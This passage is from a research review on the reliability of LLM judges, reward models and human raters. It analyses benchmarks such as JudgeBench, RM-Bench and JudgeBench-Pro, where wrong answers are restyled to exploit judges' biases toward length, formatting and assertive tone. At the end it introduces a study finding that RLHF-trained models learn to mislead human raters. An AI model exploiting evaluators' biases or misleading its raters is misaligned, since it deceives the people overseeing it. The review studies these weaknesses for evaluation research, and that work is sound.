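Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so its 86.8% is unlikely to be the limit for current judges. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much larger on reasoning than on knowledge. The Gemini 2.5 models work through a problem before replying by default, while Sonnet 4.5 does so only if a developer turns this on, which may partly explain the difference. GPT-4o is at a disadvantage throughout because the pairs are made from its own inconsistent answers.

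### Comparing how models answer with how they judge

Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the JudgeBench questions directly. The table compares their answers with their verdicts, in percent correct.

| Model | All: answers | All: verdicts | Maths: answers | Maths: verdicts | Coding: answers | Coding: verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
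| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

The paper reports that Llama answered 63.3% of the maths questions correctly, but no whole number of correct answers out of 56 gives that figure. It is possible with the 98 reasoning questions, so two columns appear to be swapped. The table above uses the corrected value.

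Each model's overall rates of answering and judging correctly are close, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that judging depends on the ability to answer. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because overall rates do not show whether a model answers and judges the same questions correctly. A model could answer only one half of the questions correctly and judge only the other half correctly, and its two rates would still match.

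In coding, all four models answered better than they judged. This may be because two correct programs can look entirely different, so writing one doesn't show whether another works. The judge still has to trace the other program or look for an input that breaks it. A maths problem, by contrast, usually has one final answer, which the judge can compare with its own.

A second set of 270 pairs further supports the idea that judges fail where their knowledge is uncertain. The pairs come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions on which it was inconsistent. Sonnet's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while four other judges lost between one and seven points. However, a model may also be unusually likely to accept its own kind of mistake, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

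### Finance questions and the effect of a correct reference

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test, which recorded whether the judge could answer each question. They used 160 questions that finance professionals wrote and answered in full, plus 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench.

In one finance question, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after a year and $9,000 at the end, and the user asks how the lease affects the accounts for 2023. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. The business has paid only $3,000 of that, so it records the remaining $4,875 as an accrued expense. A response that reported an expense of $3,000 would be plausible but wrong.

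Six models answered all 200 questions. Three experts marked each of the 1,200 responses and treated a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues then left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models judged pairs of one right and one wrong response. Since the experts had also marked the judges' own answers, the researchers could split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

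The study measures agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − e)/(1 − e),

where p is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common labels and no ties, a κ of 0.30 means 65% agreement and a κ of 0.83 means about 92%. Each judge worked with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with the expert's.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
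|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
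| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had answered wrongly. Supplying the expert's answer raised agreement on these questions from 0.30 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.92 for Llama. These questions are probably harder in general, and hard questions may be difficult to judge for other reasons, but the answer would not have helped so much if those reasons had caused most of the errors.

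The rows for correctly answered questions point to a second cause. Phi 4's agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.88 when the prompt included its own answer. Phi 4 could already produce that answer, but had not made full use of it when judging. Agreement also rose for the other four judges. On questions the judges had answered wrongly, including their own answers lowered agreement for those four and made no difference for Phi 4.

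Krumdick and colleagues also asked whether a person has to write the reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges reached a κ of 0.69 when given the expert's answer and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answer, which people had checked. The margins of error overlap. The judges' κ was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with an answer to an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a subtly wrong version of the expert's answer. Checking a model's answer may be nearly as good as writing one, at least where a model can get the answer right, but somebody still has to write the reference for questions that no available model can answer.

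Using a model's answers as references without checking them is risky, even in a well-known benchmark. MT-Bench uses GPT-4's answers as references for its maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

When judges marked one response at a time, expert references again helped every judge, but κ is a poor way to compare performance on questions a judge had answered correctly and those it had answered wrongly. With an expert reference, GPT-4o's κ was 0.81 on questions it had answered wrongly and only 0.59 on those it had answered correctly. GPT-4o is unlikely to have judged better on the questions it got wrong. κ tends to fall when most responses have the same label, as they may on easy questions. For example, if 90% of responses are right, a judge that accepts every response agrees with the experts 90%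 of the time but has a κ of zero.

### How a wrong response misleads a judge that can solve the problem

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 misgraded some elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. They tested it on ten maths questions, showing it a pair of answers from two much weaker models in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. With the ordinary prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate prompt and then received its own solution as a reference.

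Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a word problem in *Do Before You Judge* to show what can go wrong. Leo has 20 apples and gives half to his sister. He then buys 12 more and uses 5 in a pie, which leaves 10 + 12 − 5 = 17. The response to be judged adds the 12 new apples before halving and gets (20 + 12)/2 − 5 = 11.

A language model produces its working piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on all the text before it. A judge given only the question q draws its working w from the distribution p(w | q), but adding the response r to the prompt changes this to p(w | q, r). If r contains the line "20 + 12 = 32", the judge becomes more likely to write that line as its own first step. The remaining steps then lead to 11, which agrees with the response. Telling the judge to solve the question first doesn't prevent this if r is already in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found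 that GPT-4 often repeated the exact mistake in the answer it was given. Having the judge solve the question in a separate prompt keeps r out of its context until the working is finished.

The experiment was small, so the difference between 6 and 3 failures could easily be chance, though the drop from 14 to 3 is harder to attribute to chance. Given the faulty references that Krumdick and colleagues later found, GPT-4 may not have been able to solve all ten problems, and some of the 14 failures may have come from missing knowledge.

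On JudgeBench, GPT-4o improved less, from 50.9% to 56.6%, with a prompt that told it to solve the problem first. The other prompt asked only for a verdict, so the gain may come simply from having room to reason.

Misleading text can also make a judge fail on questions it could otherwise judge correctly. JudgeBench-Pro contains 1,178 pairs like those in JudgeBench, but with additions designed to trigger judges' biases. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's both-orders accuracy was 11.0% on these pairs, 40 points lower than on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 71.4%, 15 points lower. The additions do not reduce a judge's knowledge, so drops this large suggest that the judges failed to apply knowledge they had, unless the questions in JudgeBench-Pro are also harder.

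Sometimes a judge doesn't use knowledge it has because the prompt asks for something else. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested judges on explanations of why a request was denied when several reasons applied. An explanation can name a true reason and still be bad advice if fixing that reason alone would not get the request approved. Three judges rated, in the same prompt, whether the reasons were correct and whether acting on the explanation would work.

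The test scored judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. When judges rated correctness, their AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.62, and they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. On the question about acting on the advice, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92. These two judges could recognise bad advice, but their correctness ratings alone would not have shown this. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67 on the question about acting on the advice, so its poor correctness ratings may also reflect a lack of ability.

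### An experiment that separates missing from unused knowledge

A judge can miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to answer the question, or because it has the knowledge and fails to use it. In the first case, the knowledge has to come from outside, for instance from a checked reference. In the second, a better judging procedure may be enough.

Researchers can tell them apart by having the judge answer each question in a separate prompt before it judges, then sorting its wrong verdicts by whether its own answer was right. Lin and colleagues did this with eleven judges, which marked the answers of three weaker models as correct or incorrect. The table shows four of the judges on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs. Each figure is the percentage of responses on which the judge's verdict was right.

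| Judge | Judge's answer | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses rejected | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | right | 95 | 75 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | wrong | 60 | 51 | 56 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | right | 97 | 61 | 79 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | wrong | 85 | 30 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | right | 96 | 60 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | wrong | 74 | 31 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | right | 90 | 46 | 68 |
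| Gemma 3 4B | wrong | 73 | 41 | 57 |

The mean is the balanced accuracy, for which 50% is chance. Across the eleven judges, it ranges from 68% to 85% on questions the judge had answered correctly and from about 53% to 58% on the others. Judges that could not answer a question were close to guessing, as the first explanation predicts. But they also accepted between a quarter and just over half of the wrong responses to questions they had answered correctly, a sign that they had knowledge they did not use.

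Lin and colleagues conclude instead that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer. They correlated the two for each judge and dataset, controlling for whether the response was right. On three representative datasets, 25 of the 33 correlations were below 0.3. But when two yes-or-no variables have similar success rates, their correlation roughly equals the difference in one's success rate between cases where the other succeeds and cases where it fails. Llama's correlation of 0.28 on MMLU-Pro is about what its drop from 78% to 53% would produce, and a drop of that size matters in practice.

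The published rates suggest that slightly under half of the wrong verdicts from Llama and from Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro were on questions the judge had answered correctly. For the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, the share was about a quarter. As judges learn more, failure to use what they know probably accounts for a growing share of their remaining errors.

Giving the judge its own answer as a reference raised the correlations by about 0.35 on average. This means the verdicts followed the judge's own answers more closely, which is an improvement only if those answers are good. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat ordinary judging only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Below that level, a judge rejected too many correct responses because they disagreed with its own wrong answer.

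A single answer is a crude way to sort the errors, especially on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on every question by design. Researchers would do better to collect about ten answers in separate prompts and count a question as known only if nearly all of them are right. They could then rerun each wrong judgment twice, first with the judge's own most frequent answer as a reference and then with a checked one. An error that disappears with the judge's own right answer came from unused knowledge, and one that disappears only with the checked answer came from missing knowledge. Some errors would survive both steps. Even with an expert's answer in the prompt, every judge in *No Free Labels* sometimes disagreed with the experts because it misread the response or the reference.

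## How length, formatting and tone change the verdict

A judge that can answer a question correctly may still choose the wrong response because it is longer or better presented. Researchers measure this effect by keeping the error fixed and changing only the presentation.

Suppose a reward model scores a correct response higher than an unformatted wrong one by a margin m. Adding headings and bullet points to the wrong response, without correcting it, raises its score by b. If b is greater than m, the reward model now prefers the wrong response. In the example of Schrödinger's cat, m was only 0.01, and the closing phrase added 0.19.

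### The same answers in three styles

RM-Bench applies this idea to 1,327 questions in chat, maths, code and safety. For maths and code, Liu and colleagues paired correct and incorrect responses from GPT-4o, as in JudgeBench. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to add a factual error to a correct response.

Having one author for both responses avoids clues like the one *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes in RewardBench. There, the preferred response to a maths problem often has its final result in a box, while the rejected one has it after the words "# Answer". A reward model could pick the right response from that difference alone. RM-Bench's safety questions are a partial exception, because for 284 harmful requests GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful reply.

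GPT-4o tends to write detailed responses in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. Liu and colleagues used these responses as the most elaborate style. They then had GPT-4o remove the formatting to produce a detailed plain version, and summarise that version to produce a short one. Three versions of each response give nine comparisons per question. The table shows invented accuracies, in percent, for one reward model.

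| Right response | Wrong response: short | Wrong response: detailed | Wrong response: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70 | 45 | 35 |
| Detailed | 88 | 72 | 55 |
| Detailed, Markdown | 94 | 82 | 74 |

In each row, the right response stays the same while the wrong one becomes more elaborate. In the first row, accuracy falls from 70% to 35%, so the change in presentation turns a correct verdict into a wrong one on at least 35 of every 100 questions.

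Three averages summarise the table:

- Normal accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, where both responses have the same style: (70 + 72 + 74)/3 = 72%.
- Easy accuracy is the mean of the lower triangle, where the right response is the more elaborate one: (88 + 94 + 82)/3 = 88%.
- Hard accuracy is the mean of the upper triangle, where the wrong response is the more elaborate one: (45 + 35 + 55)/3 = 45%.

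A reward model that relies on content should do well on all three, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out, while one that relies on length or formatting should do well on Easy and poorly on Hard.

### What a single average hides

The invented model averages 68.3% over the nine cells. A model that scored 68.3% in every cell would have the same average, but presentation would not affect its accuracy. A model that ignored content and always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal. Its average would be 50%, the same as for random guessing.

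Two real models in Liu and colleagues' results come close to this situation. BTRM-Qwen2-7B averaged 64.9% and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct 64.8%, but BTRM scored 34.5% on Hard and SOLAR 69.4%. A model unaffected by style should have similar scores on Easy and Hard. SOLAR scored only 57.5% on Easy, so its high Hard score seems to reflect a preference for short or plain responses rather than resistance to the influence of style.

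An average score can also rise while the bias gets worse. A reward model usually computes its score from its internal representation of the last word or symbol. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) combined this with two kinds of average over the whole text. This raised the overall score of a small Phi-3.5 model from 58.0% to 59.8%, but while Easy accuracy rose from 79.1% to 92.2%, Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%.

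### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the best average, 70.1%, but scored 46.6% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents the next generation of Skywork models. The table compares both generations with other models, in percent.

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
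|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| AdaJudge on Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |

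The two Llama-3.1-8B models share a base model, so most of the difference between them must come from training. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42.4 points to 10.5. Normal accuracy also rose by 20 points, so the newer model finds more errors even when presentation doesn't help. This means that m in the earlier formula grew, whether or not b shrank.

Other recent models still do poorly on Hard. Miao and colleagues trained theirs on about 40,500 human-labeled pairs. The version based on Qwen3-8B scored 43.0% on Hard, compared with 70.1% for the Skywork model with the same base. The smallest Skywork model scored nearly as high as the others on Easy but barely above chance on Hard.

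Reward models that write out their reasoning fall in between. *CDRRM* (2026) reports a Hard score of 76.1% for the best of these among its baselines and 71.9% for the best one that uses rubrics. Its highest figure for models that return only a score is 54.3%, but it leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which had appeared eight months earlier, and Nemotron had already scored higher in 2024. For general-purpose LLM judges, the most useful recent results come from JudgeBench-Pro.

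In 2024, maths and code were the hardest areas. The leading Skywork model scored 28.4% on Hard in maths and 30.7% in code, so it rated the more elaborate wrong response higher about seven times in ten. Its average accuracy in code was only 54.5%. When a model barely distinguishes a working program from a broken one, m is small, and even a slight preference for formatting can decide the verdict. The overall average of 70.1% also obscured this weakness because it included a score of 95.7% on safety.

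Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong responses only in safety. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

*CHARM* (2025) measures the influence of style without comparing pairs. It rescales a reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1, then averages them for each of the three styles. The variance of these averages would be zero if style had no effect. For a Skywork model, it was 0.123 among right responses and 0.058 among wrong ones, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.24. Calibrating the model against ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses, lowered the variances to 0.099 and 0.049, so most of the effect remained.

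These preferences can carry over into the models that developers train. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models and the chat models that others had trained with them. Chat models tended to depend less on style when their reward models had higher Hard accuracy in chat. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and the trained models' performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07). This evidence is tentative because it comes from only four reward models.

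### How BiasScope searches for biases

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model preferred bare code to code with an explanation, but their three styles do not test this bias. They do not test tone either. *BiasReducer* (2026) does, using pairs from another benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, on qualities such as authority, assertiveness, sycophancy and sentiment. In JudgEREVA-Standard, a more formal and authoritative tone had changed few verdicts.

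All of these tests require someone to think of a bias first. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. It starts with seven known biases, including preferences for longer text, for phrases such as "studies show" and for a positive or negative tone. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the wrong responses in RewardBench to appeal to one of these biases, with instructions to leave the final answer unchanged. The judge under test then compares each rewritten response with the right one.

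When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice, and then explain it again in more depth. The teacher reads the explanations, names any bias it finds and merges near-duplicates. To check a candidate bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong responses in JudgeBench to appeal to it. The method keeps the bias j if

Err(Dⱼ) > Err(D),

where Err is the judge's error rate, D is the original set of pairs and Dⱼ is the same set with the rewritten wrong responses. The new biases join the list, and the process repeats for up to four rounds.

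Lai and colleagues ran this on seven small judges and kept between 14 and 48 biases for each. The rewriting raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points on average. It raised them most in maths, by 11.1 points, although the judges had originally made the fewest errors there. Qwen3-8B's error rate was about 37% on the original pairs. Rewriting for greater elaboration raised it to 46.8%, for length to 43.5% and for formatting to 40.5%.

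The rule for keeping a bias is lax, because any increase in the judge's error rate counts. One bias, called "moral licensing", raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, or by two or three pairs out of 620. The error rate on the original pairs varied by just as much between rounds. Some entries describe ordinary mistakes, such as "numerical bias", a tendency to miscalculate. The number of biases the method finds also depends on how much data it searches. For one judge, a single round found 12 with a quarter of RM-Bench and 27 with all of it.

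A more serious problem is that the teacher rewrites only the wrong responses. Some of the rise in errors may come from the 72-billion-parameter teacher improving the prose, regardless of the target bias. Having the same teacher rewrite the responses without a target bias would show how much.

Lai and colleagues tested whether length explained the effect by cutting the rewritten responses back to roughly their original length. For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, the error rate was 24.9% with the original responses, 46.4% with the rewritten ones and 27.9% after cutting. They conclude that length is not the key factor, since the error rate stayed above the original. But cutting removed 18.5 of the 21.5 added percentage points, and the result for a Mistral model was similar. Cutting a response can also remove its conclusion and make it less convincing, so the test leaves the role of length unclear.

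### JudgeBench-Pro and how far judges fall

To build JudgeBench-Pro, Lai and colleagues applied each of ten biases found in a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to all 620 JudgeBench pairs, producing 6,200 candidates. They kept the 1,341 that a stronger judge, Qwen3-32B, got wrong in both response orders. Four annotators then checked these pairs and removed 163 in which both responses led to the same answer, leaving 1,178.

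The biases came from a small judge, but they sharply raised the error rates of five larger models. GPT-4o's went from 36.7% to 74.7%, DeepSeek-V3's from 37.4% to 67.5%, Kimi K2's from 27.4% to 56.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 23.4% to 47.5%. Doubao-Seed-1.6 did best, going from 11.9% to 20.4%. The mean rise was 25.9 points, to an average of 53.2% on JudgeBench-Pro. One passage of the paper mistakenly gives 25.9% as that average.

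Li and colleagues later ran their seven judges on both sets. The last column below averages the drops in both-orders accuracy and in average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning. All values are in percent or percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Judge | JudgeBench, both orders | JudgeBench-Pro, both orders | Drop, knowledge | Drop, reasoning | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
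| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8 | 71.4 | 17.7 | −0.4 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6 | 63.1 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.8 | 8.4 | 29.4 | 16.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7 | 7.5 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 22.0 | 35.4 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 11.0 | 37.8 | 40.4 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4 | 15.6 | 43.4 | 46.8 | 47.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same on JudgeBench, but on the altered pairs Haiku was right in both orders less than half as often as Sonnet. Accuracy dropped less for Llama and GPT-4o-mini than for Sonnet, but they started with lower accuracy, so the smaller drops do not make them more robust. Llama kept under a quarter of its both-orders accuracy, while Sonnet kept half.

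Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing on reasoning but 17.7 points on knowledge. Doubao shows the same pattern. Its error rate fell from 5.3% to 2.0% on reasoning and rose from 19.4% to 30.5% on knowledge. Presentation seems to influence the judge more when the judge can't work out the answer and has to rely on a fact it is unsure of.

The drops overstate the effect of the rewriting, because JudgeBench-Pro also contains harder pairs. The filter did not check whether Qwen3-32B had judged the original pair correctly. If that model had been wrong in both orders on 22% of the original pairs and the rewriting had made no difference, about as many candidates would have passed as actually did. Lai and colleagues say they checked by hand that bias had caused the errors, but the annotation they describe mostly concerns whether the two answers match. Scoring each judge on the original versions of the pairs that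 passed the filter would separate the effect of the rewriting from that of the harder pairs.

### Whether a rewrite changes more than the style

Both benchmarks depend on rewrites that leave the content unchanged, but RM-Bench's average response lengths suggest that its rewrites often changed it. The table shows the average lengths of the correct responses in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

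| Area | Short | Detailed | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Maths | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

Removing the Markdown shortened the safety responses by more than half and the maths responses by nearly a third, although it should delete only symbols. The code responses changed least, shrinking by about 5%. In the published example about Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version of the right answer describes the Geiger counter, the poison and the hammer, but the plain version mentions none of them.

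The short versions omit even more because they are summaries. In chat they are about a ninth as long as the detailed ones. In two of the three Hard cells, a short correct response is compared with a longer wrong one, so a low Hard score partly reflects a preference for more information. A summary might also omit the planted error, which would make the "wrong" response correct. Such cases may have gone unnoticed, because the checks that Liu and colleagues describe for chat apply to the original responses.

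For JudgeBench, Lai and colleagues used another model to check whether the rewriting had turned wrong answers into right ones. Both responses had the same answer in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. This 1.9-point increase is small compared with the average 6.9-point rise in errors, but larger than the effect of some of the individual biases they kept.

*RATE* (2024) offers a way to reduce this problem, which is to compare two rewrites instead of a rewrite and an original. A model first removes the Markdown from a response y to give y₀, then adds Markdown back to y₀ to give y₁. The estimated effect of formatting is the average of

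R(y₁) − R(y₀).

If the first rewrite dropped the Geiger counter, both y₀ and y₁ will probably lack it, so the omission cancels out. Small changes of grammar or tone that the model makes in every rewrite also cancel out. The method works less well if adding Markdown introduces changes that removing it does not.

### When a preference for style is justified

Detail and clear formatting often help readers, because an explanation lets them check the result and numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph. A judge that gives some credit for these qualities agrees with many users, so it seems wrong to call every such preference a bias.

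This objection fails when the content stays the same and one response is wrong. One of RM-Bench's coding questions asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong response uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14. Putting the explanation into numbered steps doesn't change what the program returns. The detailed plain version is arguably worse than the short one, because it adds the false claim that Python rounds halves away from zero. A judge may reasonably like the numbered steps, which makes b positive, but it should not value them more than a working program.

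The objection is stronger for RM-Bench's chat questions, where the short correct response has about 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect one about 400. If the error is minor, a reader could learn more from the longer response. But the reader can't tell which statement is false, so the extra information is hard to use safely.

In ordinary comparisons both responses may be correct, and style is then a fair reason to prefer one. Li and colleagues did not run style tests on MT-Bench or RewardBench because people's preferences between responses from different models already include style, so rewriting the responses could invalidate the original labels. People do not always prefer the more elaborate response. *BiasReducer* includes a set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response.

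Penalising style indiscriminately creates new errors. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench but consistently lowered Easy accuracy, where the more elaborate response is the right one. Normal accuracy, where both responses have the same style, helps to distinguish a style penalty from better judgment. The penalty largely cancels out there, so Normal accuracy should stay about the same unless the model has also become better at finding errors, in which case it should rise.

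## Why human raters make the same mistakes

Reward models learn from labels, many of which come from people, so raters' bias toward polished responses can end up in the model. Studies since 2023 have found that raters often miss factual errors, particularly in confident or detailed responses. Raters are much better at noticing when a response is off task.

### Confident wording and missed errors

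In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired online crowd workers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group checked each response for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition and refusal. A second group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

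A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency, where a response misstates something in the request, lowered it much less. Raters may still care a lot about accuracy, because different people marked the errors, and an error that a rater never noticed could not affect the score.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone with hidden system prompts. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another told it to be cautious and uncertain, and two more asked for simple and complex language respectively. Because these prompts might also change how many errors a response contains, they checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

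| Tone requested | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowd workers marked factual errors three times as often in cautious responses as in assertive ones, while the authors found errors half as often in the cautious responses. Complex language had little effect on how often the crowd workers marked factual errors.

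The authors' percentages are rough because each row covers only 48 to 60 responses. The assertive and cautious responses may have contained errors equally often, but then the crowd should have marked errors equally often in both. The authors also knew what they were testing, which may have influenced their marking. The crowd's figures may understate what individual workers noticed. In the first experiment, four workers marked each response and the majority decided, so a false claim that only one of them looked up would have counted as correct. The second experiment had a similar set-up.

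### Answers with errors made to order

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) controlled the errors directly. They had GPT-4 write six versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, at about 100 words and again at about 50. They then edited the answers that did not follow the request. One version was correct and three had factual errors. The other two were written as if by learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and one with grammatical mistakes.

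Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. For example, an answer with minor errors on how to deal with stress recommends meditating with a professional called John Zen. The answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day.

Wu and Aji asked 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the answers in pairs, and GPT-4 and Claude-1 did the same. Twenty "experts" compared a sample of 200 pairs. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but Wu and Aji did not choose them for their knowledge of the topics.

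The results are ratings from Elo, the chess system whose formula Tang and colleagues used for judges. The gap between two answers' ratings gives an expected score, where a tie counts as half a win. Each cell shows the rating of the 100-word version, then that of the 50-word version.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
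| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

The crowd barely distinguished the answers. In its ratings, the long correct answer had an expected score of 59% against the long answer with major errors, compared with 83% for the experts and 97% for GPT-4. The crowd also rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one. A single minor error made little difference to any of the judges. The correct answer's expected score against an answer with a minor error was 54% for the experts and 60% for GPT-4.

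GPT-4 made a different mistake, rating the correct answer with poor grammar (771) below the well-written one with major factual errors (861). It also preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one. It sometimes chose the longer answer even when its explanation identified serious errors.

Wu and Aji conclude that crowd workers did not check facts unless an error was glaring, while the experts and the models checked them imperfectly. They inferred this from the ratings and did not record whether anyone looked anything up. The experts' ratings are also less precise, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

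To remedy this, Wu and Aji propose rating accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which worked for GPT-4. On accuracy alone, it gave the short correct answer 1158 and the long one with several minor errors 993, reversing their order. The answer with poor grammar rose to 1018, well above the answer with major errors, which scored 794.

Crowd raters did not improve when judging accuracy specifically, rating the long answer with several minor errors 73 points above the short correct one, compared with 62 points on overall quality. However, GPT-4 judged each quality in a separate prompt, while people judged all three on one page, so their impression of one quality could have influenced their ratings of the others.

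### Three minutes to check a persuasive answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to raters after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward meant to predict human approval.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests and run it. The 35 reading raters were native English speakers, many of whom said they were teachers, writers or editors. The ten programming raters were students with Python experience.

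The table compares raters' performance on outputs from before and after RLHF, in percent. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both times.

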